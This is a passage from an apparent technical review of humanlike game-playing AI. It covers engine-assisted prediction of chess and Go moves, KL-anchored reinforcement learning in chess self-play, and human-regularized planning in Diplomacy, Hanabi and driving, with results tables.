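| Sound | Another move | 23,456 | 4.2% higher |

Carlson calls the 41% improvement the sharpest evidence of expert calculation, but the way he selected the positions exaggerates the improvement. Any system that raises the probability of Stockfish's top move will do well on positions where the player made that move, and badly on the rest. A fairer test combines all the positions where the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a serious mistake, whatever the player did. These positions make up 5% of the total and account for about a third of the net improvement. This still supports Carlson's view that engine scores are especially useful where the obvious move fails.

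The engine could also be improving predictions because some players were secretly using engines. Bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules supplied 76–98% of the raw positions from players rated above 3000. Carlson removed those accounts, though some cheats may have gone undetected. Predictions improved for 91% of the 105 remaining players above 3000, so a few undetected cheats are unlikely to explain the result.

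Players might instead have memorized moves from engines. Go provides a good test of this because professionals had no superhuman program to copy in 2014–15, just before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Carlson compared their games with professional games from 2025, using KataGo's human network in place of Maia-3 and a KataGo search in place of Stockfish. Adding the search results lowered NLL by 1.8% for the earlier professionals and 2.2% for the later ones, a difference well within the margin of error. In chess, too, Matilda's gain was only 0.2% in the opening moves, where memorized preparation matters most, and 3–4% from the middlegame onwards.

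The same method gave no measurable gain in predicting amateur Go players of 5 dan and above. This could mean that amateurs calculate too little for the search to help, but Carlson also used a weaker search for their games. He ran a single search of 100 visits on each amateur position, which left about two thirds of the candidate moves without statistics, while in the professional positions he ran a separate search of 150 visits on each candidate. A small benefit in a few sharp positions could also have disappeared in the average.

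The amateur result seems to conflict with the Blend model's gain of 6 points at 6 dan. But Ogawa and colleagues started from a small imitator with much room to improve, while Carlson started from KataGo's human network and retrained a correction even for the version without search. That retraining alone lowered NLL by almost 3% for the amateurs and may have captured much of what engine evidence would otherwise have added.

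Showing that the players were calculating is harder. The network can learn from an engine score that a move is bad, but a master may know this at a glance. Ruoss and colleagues showed with their chess network that a single pass can reproduce much of what search finds. Maia-3 learned from relatively few elite games, so it may lack patterns that elite players recognize immediately. Engine scores would compensate for those missing patterns just as they would for missing calculation.

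The search of Jacob and colleagues helped more when players had longer to think, which suggests calculation. The evidence for Matilda is mixed. It gained more in rapid than in blitz, but Maia-3's lack of rapid training would have the same effect. Within the games, Matilda reduced NLL by 4.1% when players had less than ten seconds left and by 2.6% when they had more than a minute. If anything, this suggests recognition, though the mix of players and positions may also have differed. The safest conclusion is that expert moves reflect tactical knowledge that the human policies lack, whether the experts calculate it or recognize it.

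### Better prediction is not greater strength

Matilda uses the engine to predict people's moves, and its training penalizes it for playing better than they do. Its 66.1% accuracy is therefore not evidence of a very strong program that still plays like a person. A perfect model of 3000-rated players, sampled at temperature 1, would play at about 3000. Carlson released Matilda as a playable chess engine but reports no results from games.

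To make such a program stronger than the people it imitates, a developer would have to give the engine more weight than is best for predicting their moves, which in the Blend model means lowering α. For 6-dan Go players, prediction accuracy peaked with α at 0.54, and KataGo's policy alone matched fewer moves than the imitator alone. A setting between 0.54 and KataGo alone may produce a program that is much stronger than the people it imitates and only slightly less like them, as Jacob and colleagues found with light search. Ogawa and colleagues leave for future work whether the Blend model's play seems human-like to people and whether it matches the level of those it imitates.

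## Reinforcement learning with an anchor in chess

Search and blending correct a policy's choices during play without changing the network. RL trains the network itself, so the resulting policy can play the better moves in a single pass.

RL learns only from the moves the policy plays, and each success makes a move more likely to be played again. Once a move's probability reaches zero, the policy never plays it, so further training cannot bring it back. A few lucky results with a worse move early on can therefore eliminate a better one for good.

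### What each direction of the penalty discourages

The usual remedy is an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over all legal moves, including pointless ones. An anchor spreads it more selectively, and the direction of the KL divergence determines which departures from the anchor are penalized most. Suppose an anchor splits its play almost evenly between moves A and B and hardly ever plays C.

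| Policy π | A | B | C | KL(π‖anchor) | KL(anchor‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the anchor | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Drops B | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.68 | 2.75 |
| Takes up C | 25% | 25% | 50% | 2.76 | 0.69 |

The penalties differ because each divergence weights moves by how often its first policy plays them. Reverse KL, KL(π‖anchor), gives almost no weight to a move that π has dropped. Forward KL, KL(anchor‖π), gives B half the weight and C almost none, matching how often the anchor plays them.

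### Two thousand steps of self-play

Miłosz and colleagues compared these penalties on the Chessformer network described earlier, which learned from Leela's search and is rated 2374 on an engine scale when it plays without search. A move that is good for a program that will search again next turn may be poor for one that won't. The training games were also played with search, so they led to positions that the network wouldn't reach on its own. Self-play without search avoids both problems.

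The anchor was a frozen copy of the same network, so it came from an engine's search and not from people. The experiment did not measure human-likeness.

Each training step used one move from each of 1,024 games, about two million moves in all. To judge a move, the program compared its expected score before and after:

advantage = (1 − v(next position)) − v(current position)

Here v is the network's value estimate for the player to move. After the move it is the opponent's turn, so the formula subtracts the new estimate from 1. If a move raises the player's expected score from 0.50 to 0.55, its advantage is 0.05 and training makes the move more likely.

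The researchers trained the network with no penalty, with an entropy bonus, and with an anchor in each direction. They ran each version once with the temperature fixed at 1 and once with it falling towards zero as the predicted result became more certain, so that self-play finished decided games quickly. For each penalty, they tried five weights from 0.0001 to 1 and kept the one whose network solved the most of 10,000 puzzles, which was 0.01 for both anchors.

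The table gives the change in Elo from the untrained base and the accuracy on a larger set of 100,000 Lichess puzzles, of which the base solved 93.85%.

| Penalty | Puzzles, fixed temperature | Puzzles, adaptive temperature | Elo, fixed temperature | Elo, adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.04% | 94.06% | −0.5 | +9.8 |
| Entropy bonus | 94.00% | 94.90% | +6.6 | −5.8 |
| Reverse KL | 94.78% | 94.83% | +9.6 | +16.2 |
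| Forward KL | 94.72% | 94.87% | +16.6 | +11.7 |

The two best ratings, +16.6 for forward KL and +16.2 for reverse KL, are nearly equal, but they come from different temperature settings. Forward KL leads by 7 points at the fixed temperature, and reverse KL leads by 4.5 at the adaptive one. Each rating has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the experiment gives no reason to think either direction produces a stronger player.

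The gains over the base are small too. A lead of 16 Elo means scoring about 52%. Miłosz and colleagues ran each version only once, and they note that the best of many results is probably partly luck. In 1,000 games against the base, the version with no penalty at the fixed temperature scored 53%, although its rating from the whole tournament was slightly lower than the base's.

The entropy bonus was much more sensitive to its weight. At the fixed temperature, it lowered the network's rating by 119 Elo at a weight of 0.01 and by 576 Elo at a weight of 1.

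Puzzle errors followed a U-shaped curve as the anchor weight increased for forward KL with the adaptive temperature. The network got 5.94% of puzzles wrong with no penalty, 5.13% with an anchor weight of 0.01 and 5.91% with a weight of 1. A very large weight would keep the error rate at the base's 6.15%. Jacob and colleagues also found that a moderate anchor weight worked best, but they measured how well a program predicted people. As Miłosz and colleagues note, U-shaped curves are typical of penalties, so this result doesn't show that forward KL is special.

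### What happened to variety

The ratings come from games in which each program always played its top-ranked move, so they don't measure what happened to the rest of the policy. Miłosz and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a program would play a puzzle's entire solution if it sampled its moves from the policy.

They summarized these probabilities with a geometric mean, which falls sharply if any solution's probability is close to zero. For example, probabilities of 80%, 80% and 0.1% have an ordinary mean of 53% but a geometric mean of 9%.

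To measure variety, they sampled different sequences of four half-moves from the initial position until the sequences covered 95% of the policy's play. The table gives results for the adaptive temperature with every penalty weight set to 0.01. Hard puzzles are those rated 2400 or higher.

| Policy | Hard puzzles, geometric mean | Hard puzzles, ordinary mean | Mate in five, geometric mean | Opening sequences |
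|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 19.9% | 30.2% | 16.1% | 15,000 |
| No penalty | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.1% | 1 |
| Entropy bonus | 10.3% | 38.1% | 1.1% | 4,100 |
| Reverse KL | 17.8% | 56.9% | 12.6% | 700 |
| Forward KL | 23.6% | 52.6% | 16.9% | 1,400 |

Without a penalty, the policy came to play a single opening sequence 99.9% of the time. It found some hard solutions almost every time and others almost never, which is why its two means are so far apart. None of this lowered its rating, because the rating games started from a book of varied openings.

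The entropy bonus preserved more variety, but much of that variety consisted of bad moves. The network still ranked the mating move first in nearly every mate-in-one position, but its probability of playing that move fell from 91.5% to 39.9%.

Forward KL kept about twice as many opening sequences as reverse KL. In one sharp line of the Sicilian Defence, about 20 sequences made up 95% of forward KL's play, compared with seven or eight for reverse KL. Forward KL was also the only version to beat the base on hard puzzles and on mates of every length, judged by the geometric mean, though reverse KL did better on puzzles rated below about 2000.

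Even with forward KL, the model lost more than 90% of the base model's opening variety on this measure. The loss may be especially large in the opening because every new training game started from the initial position.

### Training promoted near misses

The base chose a wrong move at 6,840 positions in the large puzzle set. Whether the anchored versions corrected a mistake depended strongly on how much probability the base had given the right move.

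| Base's probability for the right move | Positions | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | 0% |
| 5–15% | 1,345 | about 4% |
| 15–30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | about 41% |

The wrong move had typically led the right one by only 6.5 percentage points where training corrected the mistake, compared with 24 points where it didn't. The direction of the KL penalty made little difference. Forward and reverse KL both solved the same 1,198 new puzzles, while forward KL alone solved another 207 and reverse KL alone another 180. The puzzles that only forward KL solved were slightly harder on average.

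Miłosz and colleagues explain the 5% threshold by arguing that training can't reinforce a move until the policy plays it. This can't be the whole explanation, since a policy plays a move with a 4% probability once in every 25 visits on average. The puzzle positions would also rarely arise in self-play, so the network must have improved on them by learning from similar positions. Two thousand steps may have been too few to overcome a large deficit. The results don't show whether longer training would lower the threshold.

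In many cases the network's value estimate contained information that its policy lacked. In one puzzle, the value estimate rated a queen sacrifice as a certain win and every other move at 62% or lower, yet the policy ranked the sacrifice third. Self-play can transfer such knowledge to the policy, but it can also reinforce a mistake. In another position, training with forward KL raised the probability of a losing knight check from 31% to 60%, although a different check by the same knight would have won.

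### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

The self-play version with an entropy bonus and adaptive temperature solved more puzzles than any other self-play version, but its rating was no better than the base model's. A version with a bonus weight of 1 and a fixed temperature solved 83% of the smaller puzzle set but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the base model.

Miłosz and colleagues trained another copy of the base on puzzle solutions, again for 2,000 steps, to produce the puzzle-trained model mentioned earlier. On puzzles it hadn't seen, its accuracy rose from 93.85% to 96.80%, and on hard puzzles from 60.0% to 68.0%, several times the gain from self-play. But its rating fell by 258 points, and it won only 169 of 1,000 games against the base, with 101 draws.

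The researchers blame the choice of training positions. A puzzle position nearly always contains a winning tactic, while most positions in a game don't. A network trained only on puzzles may learn to play as if every position had one, and testing it on puzzles can't reveal this. Self-play trains the policy on the positions its own moves produce, including quiet ones where the best move just avoids trouble.

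### Direction or strength of the penalty?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that variety depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and the size of the rewards, and less on direction. They ask which policy would be best if training worked perfectly. With reverse KL, the answer is the anchored-policy formula from the section on search, with reward R in place of value. The odds of one move against another are then

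π(a)/π(b) = [τ(a)/τ(b)] · exp[(R(a) − R(b))/λ]

Suppose the anchor τ gives two answers the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1. With an anchor weight of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the higher-reward answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The policy collapses in this case because training has correctly optimized the objective the developers set.

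If two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1 and their odds stay the same as in the anchor, whatever the weight. The same holds for forward KL. Lowering the weight therefore helps a good answer that is improbable under the anchor only if that answer also has a higher reward.

When a rare answer earns more than a common one, the weight on the anchor determines which of the two the policy prefers. In one simulation, the rarer of two good answers had a reward of 1 and the more common one 0.75. The natural logarithms of their probabilities under the anchor differed by 1.9, so the preference should switch at a weight of 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. It switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

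Reverse KL's reputation for settling on one option comes partly from cases where the model is too simple to represent several. A bell curve fitted to data with two peaks can only match one peak or cover both badly. A chess policy can give every legal move its own probability, so it doesn't have this limit.

The theory describes the best possible policy, but training may not reach it. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to answer either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed onto a single answer. The best policy would have kept the original model's odds, which favoured 1. Most runs ended with 1, but any run that ended with only 2 can't have reached that policy. Chance successes that reinforce themselves, as described at the start of this section, are a likely cause.

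The researchers address this by raising the rewards of good answers that the anchor rarely gives, just enough to make all good answers equally likely. With this change, many runs produced 1 and 2 almost equally often, and the method worked with either direction of KL. It would be a poor choice for a humanlike chess program, which should play each sound move as often as people do.

Evidence from other language models is mixed. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that forward KL preserved several styles of solution, while reverse KL left only one. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), however, reverse KL worked better for mathematics. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that neither forward nor reverse KL prevents collapse. The conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is more cautious than the first version, and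 lists the type of penalty among the factors that jointly determine the result.

The chess experiment doesn't settle whether the direction of the KL penalty affects variety, because at the same weight the forward KL policy stayed closer to the base than the reverse KL policy did. At the fixed temperature, KL(base‖π) averaged 0.22 for the forward KL policy and 0.60 for the reverse KL policy, while KL(π‖base) averaged 0.12 and 0.18 respectively. Forward KL may therefore have preserved more variety simply because it was the stronger penalty. Miłosz and colleagues compared variety only at a weight of 0.01, so a heavier reverse KL penalty might have preserved just as much.

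### If the anchor were human

No published study of chess or Go appears to have trained a human policy with RL and then measured how humanlike it remained. The closest is AlphaGo, whose human policy Silver and colleagues trained with RL on about 1.3 million games without an anchor. They reported how often the new policy beat the old one, but not how often it still matched human moves. Outside chess and Go, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) used reverse KL to anchor RL to human play, and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) used forward KL to anchor it to human driving.

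An engine anchor can't replace a human one. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that strong versions of the chess engine Leela matched human moves about equally well at every skill level. One version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Keeping a policy close to Leela therefore doesn't keep it close to players of any particular skill level.

The danger of collapse should also apply to a human anchor, because it arises when a policy learns from its own choices, wherever the policy came from. The pattern of near misses probably applies too. If so, short training would strengthen a human policy mainly by promoting good moves that people already consider, and would rarely teach it moves that people overlook. The gain of 16 Elo is a poor guide to how much a human policy would improve, because such a policy has many more mistakes to correct than Leela's network.

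The direction of the KL divergence could matter more with a human anchor, because people often favour bad moves. Suppose 60% of players choose a move with an expected score of 0.3 and the other 40% choose one worth 0.6. With an anchor weight of 0.01, the best policy under reverse KL practically never makes the mistake, while the best policy under forward KL still makes it about 2% of the time. A strong program that sampled its moves from the forward-KL policy would lose many games to such blunders, but it could avoid them by always playing the top-ranked move. A program meant to resemble weaker players should keep some of those mistakes.

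The weight would also need to change. Miłosz and colleagues chose 0.01 because it solved the most puzzles. At that weight, if training reached the best policy under reverse KL, an advantage of 0.05 in expected score over another move would multiply a move's odds relative to that other move by about 150, and little of people's preference between the two would survive. Jacob and colleagues' search was best at predicting the moves of 1900-rated players with a weight of about 0.14 on the same scale. That figure is only a rough guide to RL, but it suggests a humanlike policy needs a much stronger anchor than a good puzzle solver.

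The experiment would be fairly easy to run, because Monroe and colleagues built Maia-3 on the same architecture as the Leela network. It would have to measure NLL as well as move-matching accuracy, since a policy can collapse without changing its top-ranked moves. It would also have to separate better judgment from less random play. When Miłosz and colleagues had the programs sample moves from their policies, the adaptive temperature alone raised the untrained base's rating by 361 Elo. The experiment should therefore compare a human policy strengthened by RL with the original policy at a lower temperature.

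## Games where others must understand the player

In chess and Go, a program can win with moves that nobody understands. A perfect strategy guarantees a certain result whoever the opponent is, so a self-play program can become very strong without any information about how people play. This guarantee holds only in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. When a player needs other people's help, good play also depends on what those people expect.

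Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road and pass safely only if both drivers keep left or both keep right. A program trained by self-play settles on one side, and chance early in training determines which. If it settles on left, it always passes copies of itself safely but collides with every driver who keeps right. More self-play won't help, because the program already earns the highest possible reward. If a game contains ten such choices and people have a fixed habit for each, a program that settles each one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching every habit.

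*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin et al.) gives language as the clearest example. Programs that learned to talk only with each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

### Chess with a weaker partner

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studies two forms of chess in which each side pairs a strong program, the senior, with a weak one, the junior (Maia 1100). In *tag team*, a coin toss before each move decides which partner makes it, and the two can't consult. In *hand and brain*, which people also play, the senior names a type of piece and the junior chooses a move for a piece of that type.

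One team's senior was always Leela, with a small network and a search of 1,500 nodes. The researchers estimate its strength at about 3050 Elo. They built three rivals for the other team:

- Tree adds search to Maia, using Maia's own policy and values. It has no engine knowledge.
- Expector uses models of the other players and an engine's evaluations. In tag team, it looks two half-moves ahead and averages over every way the coin could fall. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves its junior might make with each type of piece.
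- Attuned is a copy of Leela that the researchers trained further on games between teams of Leela and Maia.

The table gives each program's share of the points. The figures for ordinary chess are for the versions built for tag team.

| Senior | Alone against Leela | Tag team | Hand and brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.5% | 56.5% | 60.0% |
| Expector | 14.0% | 66.5% | 56.5% |
| Attuned | 12.5% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
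| Maia 1100 | 0% | 7.5% | 27.5% |

Tree loses almost every ordinary game to Leela, yet its team beats Leela's in both variants. Maia is weak and similar to the junior but does badly as a senior, so those two traits aren't enough to make a good senior.

In tag team, Expector's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, reducing its chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But Expector's junior lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's junior lost 4.21. Leela's search assumes that Leela will make every later move, so Leela can enter a position where only one difficult move is good and leave its junior, Maia, to find it.

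Expector gained more by tricking the opposing junior than by helping its own. A version that could only set traps scored 62.5%, and one that could only help scored 57.0%. In hand and brain, Tree's instructions made its own junior's moves slightly worse on average, and its advantage seems to have come from the mistakes it provoked. A good model of weaker players is useful for both helping and tricking them, so success in these games doesn't measure cooperation alone.

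No people took part in these experiments, but Hamade and colleagues replaced the junior with models of 23 individual Lichess players. Expector had access only to the generic Maia closest to each player's rating. Expector's median score fell to 53.3%, but it still beat Leela's team.

### Diplomacy and the loss of cooperation

In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and try to control 18 of its 34 supply centres. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit in attack or defence, and a player is unlikely to win without such help. In the *no-press* version, the players can't talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their orders. If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all the players' squares. Equally skilled players would average 14.3% each.

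*No Press Diplomacy* (2019) trained a policy on human games and then improved it with self-play RL. The table shows how often each version supported other players' units and how much of that support was effective. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Player | Support orders for other players | Share of these that were effective | Effective help, as a share of all support orders |
|---|---|---|---|
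| People, no-press games | 14.7% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Human policy | 7.4% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| After self-play RL | 9.1% | 5.3% | 0.5% |

RL made the program offer help slightly more often, but the help was less useful. Jacob and colleagues call this a breakdown in cooperation. Effective help fell by about a third, from a level that was already below people's.

The program's gains also carried over poorly to other players. In Jacob and colleagues' tests, one copy of the RL program scored 18.9% against six copies of the human policy it had started from. Against six copies of a different human policy, it scored 10.5%, no better than the 11.6% its starting policy scored against the same opponents.

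Later RL programs played much better but still not like people. Jacob and colleagues tested how often two of them correctly predicted the order a person gave to a unit. DORA, which learned without human data, was right 29.1% of the time, compared with 37.8% for a related program that started from human play. DORA's method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where cooperation is impossible, but in the full game DORA does very well with copies of itself and poorly with anyone else.

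### Planning for seven players at once

Standard Monte Carlo tree search doesn't suit Diplomacy, because the value of an order depends on what the other six players are ordering at the same moment. Jacob and colleagues therefore developed *piKL-hedge*, which takes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from a human policy, then simulates the current turn hundreds of times. A value network trained on human games scores the results.

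For each player, the method keeps a running average Q(a) of how well the set of orders a would have done against the others' simulated choices. In the next round, the player chooses a with a probability proportional to

exp{[Q(a) + λ · ln τ(a)] / (κ + λ)}

Here τ is the human policy, λ is the anchor weight, and κ shrinks over the rounds. Once κ is close to zero, this becomes τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the anchored-policy formula used for chess. The program's final policy is the average over all the rounds.

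Unlike in chess, Q(a) depends on six other policies, each with its own anchor. Anchoring therefore keeps the program's play close to human play and also makes it predict human-like play from the other players.

The table shows how one copy of the program scored against six copies of the human policy.

| Anchor weight λ | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
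| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| No anchor | 46.5% |

With an anchor weight of 0.1, the program predicted human orders as accurately as the human policy did and scored about 1.4 times as much. With a weight of 0.001, it scored higher than the search without an anchor and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately.

In the chess and Go experiments, every reduction in the anchor weight made the program stronger, but in Diplomacy, strength peaked at a small positive weight. This is likely because a search with no anchor is optimized against six opponents who are also searching for their best orders, while the actual opponents follow human habits.

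The advantage depends on who else is playing. In a pool of eight different programs, the version with a weight of 0.001 averaged 32.9%, and a similar search without an anchor averaged 31.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. With a weight of 0.01, the anchored program scored slightly lower than the search without an anchor.

### A range of anchor weights

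Some people play by habit and others calculate carefully, but a single anchor weight models everyone the same way. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore drew each player's weight at random in every round of planning, from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1. Their program, Diplodocus, used this mixture to predict the other players but chose its own orders with a weight of 0.0001. It used a heavier weight only on the first turn, to vary its openings and keep them closer to human ones.

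Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High also used this planning method during self-play. Diplodocus-Low trained with weights of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. Diplodocus-High got stronger while remaining good at predicting human orders. Without an anchor, programs moved further from human play as training continued, even when they started from a human policy.

The researchers then held a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, and all the players were anonymous. Two other programs, DORA and BRBot, also took part. BRBot had learned to score as highly as possible against the human policy, with nothing keeping its own play close to that policy. The ranking uses Elo and covers the 43 participants who played at least five games.

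| Participant | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

DORA scored about half as much as either version of Diplodocus, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The tournament can't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. In a separate test against other programs, Diplodocus scored 28–29% and BRBot 18%. But five of the eight programs in that pool used the same planning method as Diplodocus, so its assumptions about the other players were unusually accurate.

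BRBot exploited knowledge of how people play, but nothing kept its own moves close to human play. That knowledge was enough to put it well ahead of DORA, so most of the benefit of human data in this tournament may have come from predicting people rather than resembling them.

Three expert players reviewed games by all four programs without knowing which was which. Each named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. But they disagreed sharply about the details. One expert called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional", while another called it "very weak".

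Their comments on the other two programs were more consistent. One wrote that DORA "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do", for example by repeatedly expecting a neighbour not to attack. The same expert found that BRBot offered to cooperate with every player at once, so its offers gave none of them any information. A person would become suspicious of such offers, but the human policy BRBot trained against probably didn't react that way.

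### Hanabi

Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. They have a limited number of hints to help each other play the cards in order, and the highest score is 25. A hint can imply more than it states, so partners need to interpret it the same way.

Jacob and colleagues trained a human policy on about 236,000 two-player games, and it predicted 63.6% of people's moves. Adding a search with no anchor cut this to 25.3%. They also had pairs of programs play together, each always choosing its top-ranked move.

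| Players using search | No anchor | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 22.8 | 23.1 |
| Both | 20.0 | 23.7 |

Without any search, the pair averaged 19.7. Each program's search assumes that its partner follows the human policy. If only one partner searches, the assumption is correct and the anchor makes little difference. If both search without an anchor, neither follows the human policy, so the assumption is wrong and almost all the benefit of searching disappears. The anchor keeps both close enough to the human policy for the assumption to work.

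In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested a more elaborate program with people. They modelled players of different strengths by running search with a range of anchor weights, then used anchored RL to train a partner for those models. For comparison, they trained another program, without an anchor, to be the best partner for a plain human policy.

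In single games with 56 volunteers, the anchored program averaged 17.2 points, the other program 16.7, and human experts 14.5, with standard errors all above one point. When experts played repeatedly with both programs, they averaged 22.2 points and got a perfect score in 32% of games with the anchored one, compared with 21.2 points and 23% with the other. Both differences narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. As with BRBot, a program with a model of people but no anchor on its own play did nearly as well as the anchored one.

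Tests with people are expensive, so researchers often use human-like policies as substitutes. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides these for Hanabi, but notes that only games with real people can fully validate them.

### How little human driving is enough

Drivers also depend on one another's expectations, and a reward for arriving safely doesn't specify most of their habits. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data a driving model trained by self-play needs to fit in with human traffic.

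They trained policies to imitate human drivers, using 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of recorded driving, and used each as the anchor for a new policy that learned by self-play. The reward was +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Each new policy practised for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

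To test a policy, the researchers placed it in recorded traffic scenes, where it controlled one car and the others followed the paths that people had driven. The recorded cars can't react and sometimes hit the test car from behind, so the researchers counted *at-fault* collisions separately. The table gives results for 10,000 new scenes. A success means reaching the destination without colliding or leaving the road.

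| Human data in the anchor | Successes | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 97.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data added little. With only ten minutes, total collisions rose. All the anchored policies left the road about twice as often as the one without an anchor, so the success rate hardly changed. An imitation model trained on the full dataset, about 52 days of driving, had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6% and succeeded in only 65% of scenes.

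The anchor, a policy trained on 30 minutes of data, succeeded in just 37% of scenes by itself. That was enough, because the new policy learned to drive through self-play and needed the anchor only to push it towards one of many workable driving styles. Choosing among those styles probably takes far less data than learning to drive.

Anchored policies also drove more slowly, taking 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for policies without an anchor. The anchor reduced the car's error along the direction of travel, measured against the recorded driver, from 13.3 to 5.6 metres. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23% to 2%. People slow down partly so that others can react, but a slower car is also less likely to hit anything. The study had no comparison policy that was simply slower, so we can't tell the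 effect of human conventions from that of general caution.

The anchor raised the driving's realism score from 0.680 to 0.725. The imitation model scored higher, at 0.755, despite its many failures, so a model can look human without coping well with human traffic.

### Human habits or shared habits?

An anchor might make a program a better partner because human conventions are good, or only because the other players follow them. The best test comes from chess, where Hamade and colleagues weakened Stockfish to about the strength of Maia 1100 and used it as the junior in tag team. They built one version of Expector for Maia and another for the weakened Stockfish, then tested each version with both juniors.

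| Expector built for | With Maia 1100 | With weakened Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 66.5% | 44.0% |
| Weakened Stockfish | 43.5% | 55.0% |

Each version of Expector beat Leela's team when paired with the junior it was built for and lost when paired with the other. Modelling human play hurt its results when the partner did not play like a person. The two juniors were equally strong, so Expector had to be fitted to its partner's habits as well as its partner's strength.

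The Hanabi results support the same conclusion. The anchor added almost four points when two programs were both searching and no person was playing. Any good policy that both programs knew might have worked as well as the human one. Bakhtin and colleagues also note that two equally well-trained self-play programs can play badly together because they have settled on different conventions.

In driving, the researchers also tested their policies in traffic that followed simple rules instead of recorded human paths. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the three larger anchors reduced at-fault collisions by an average of 2.4 percentage points in human traffic and 0.9 in rule-based traffic. The larger reduction in human traffic is consistent with shared habits mattering. The smaller reduction in rule-based traffic could come from caution, or from habits the rule-based cars share with people, such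 as staying in lane and keeping a safe distance.

Another group of policies learned to drive in recorded human traffic, with no anchor and no self-play. They caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with human traffic, fewer than any anchored policy, but in 0.8–1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves. Practice in human traffic can therefore teach a policy to fit in with human drivers, even when it isn't penalized for departing from human behaviour.

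Some human conventions may still be better than the alternatives. Leaving a long gap to the car ahead is safer whoever is driving that car. But keeping right is inherently no better than keeping left, and it earns more reward only while other drivers keep right too. If most cars came to share a different convention learned through self-play, following that one would earn more reward, and only the anchor would keep a program to the human rule.

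## Timing, plans, mistakes and personal style

Move-matching accuracy ignores timing, so two chess programs can get the same score even if one replies instantly and the other pauses before a sacrifice. It also counts each position separately, so it can't show whether a program carries out plans, makes the mistakes typical of its level or plays like a particular person. Researchers have tested most of these features in programs that imitate people, but rarely again after adding search. Nobody appears to have retrained a chess or Go policy that imitates people with RL and then measured these features, so the evidence about RL comes from programs trained entirely by self-play.

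### Thinking time and resignation

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues found that Allie's predictions of how long a person would think in blitz games had a correlation of 0.697 with real thinking times. The predictions therefore account for about half of the variation (0.697² ≈ 0.49).

Allie tends to predict shorter times than people take, probably because most blitz moves take less than five seconds and a short guess is usually safe. Its training also penalizes the square of the error, which favours average times. If half of players recapture a piece in one second and the other half spend nine seconds looking for something better, Allie's best prediction is five seconds, even though no player takes five seconds.

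One opponent, rated 1637, said Allie "understood when it had to move fast". But another, rated 1998, found it strange that Allie took a few seconds to capture a rook, because a person would have planned the capture a move earlier.

Allie treats resignation as a possible move. In the tests, it resigned when it rated resignation more likely than any legal move and its value estimate was below −0.9, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the person did and in 0.1% of those where the person played on. Even 0.1% matters, because people play on in nearly every position. If people resigned in one position out of 100, Allie would resign wrongly about once for every nine times it resigned correctly.

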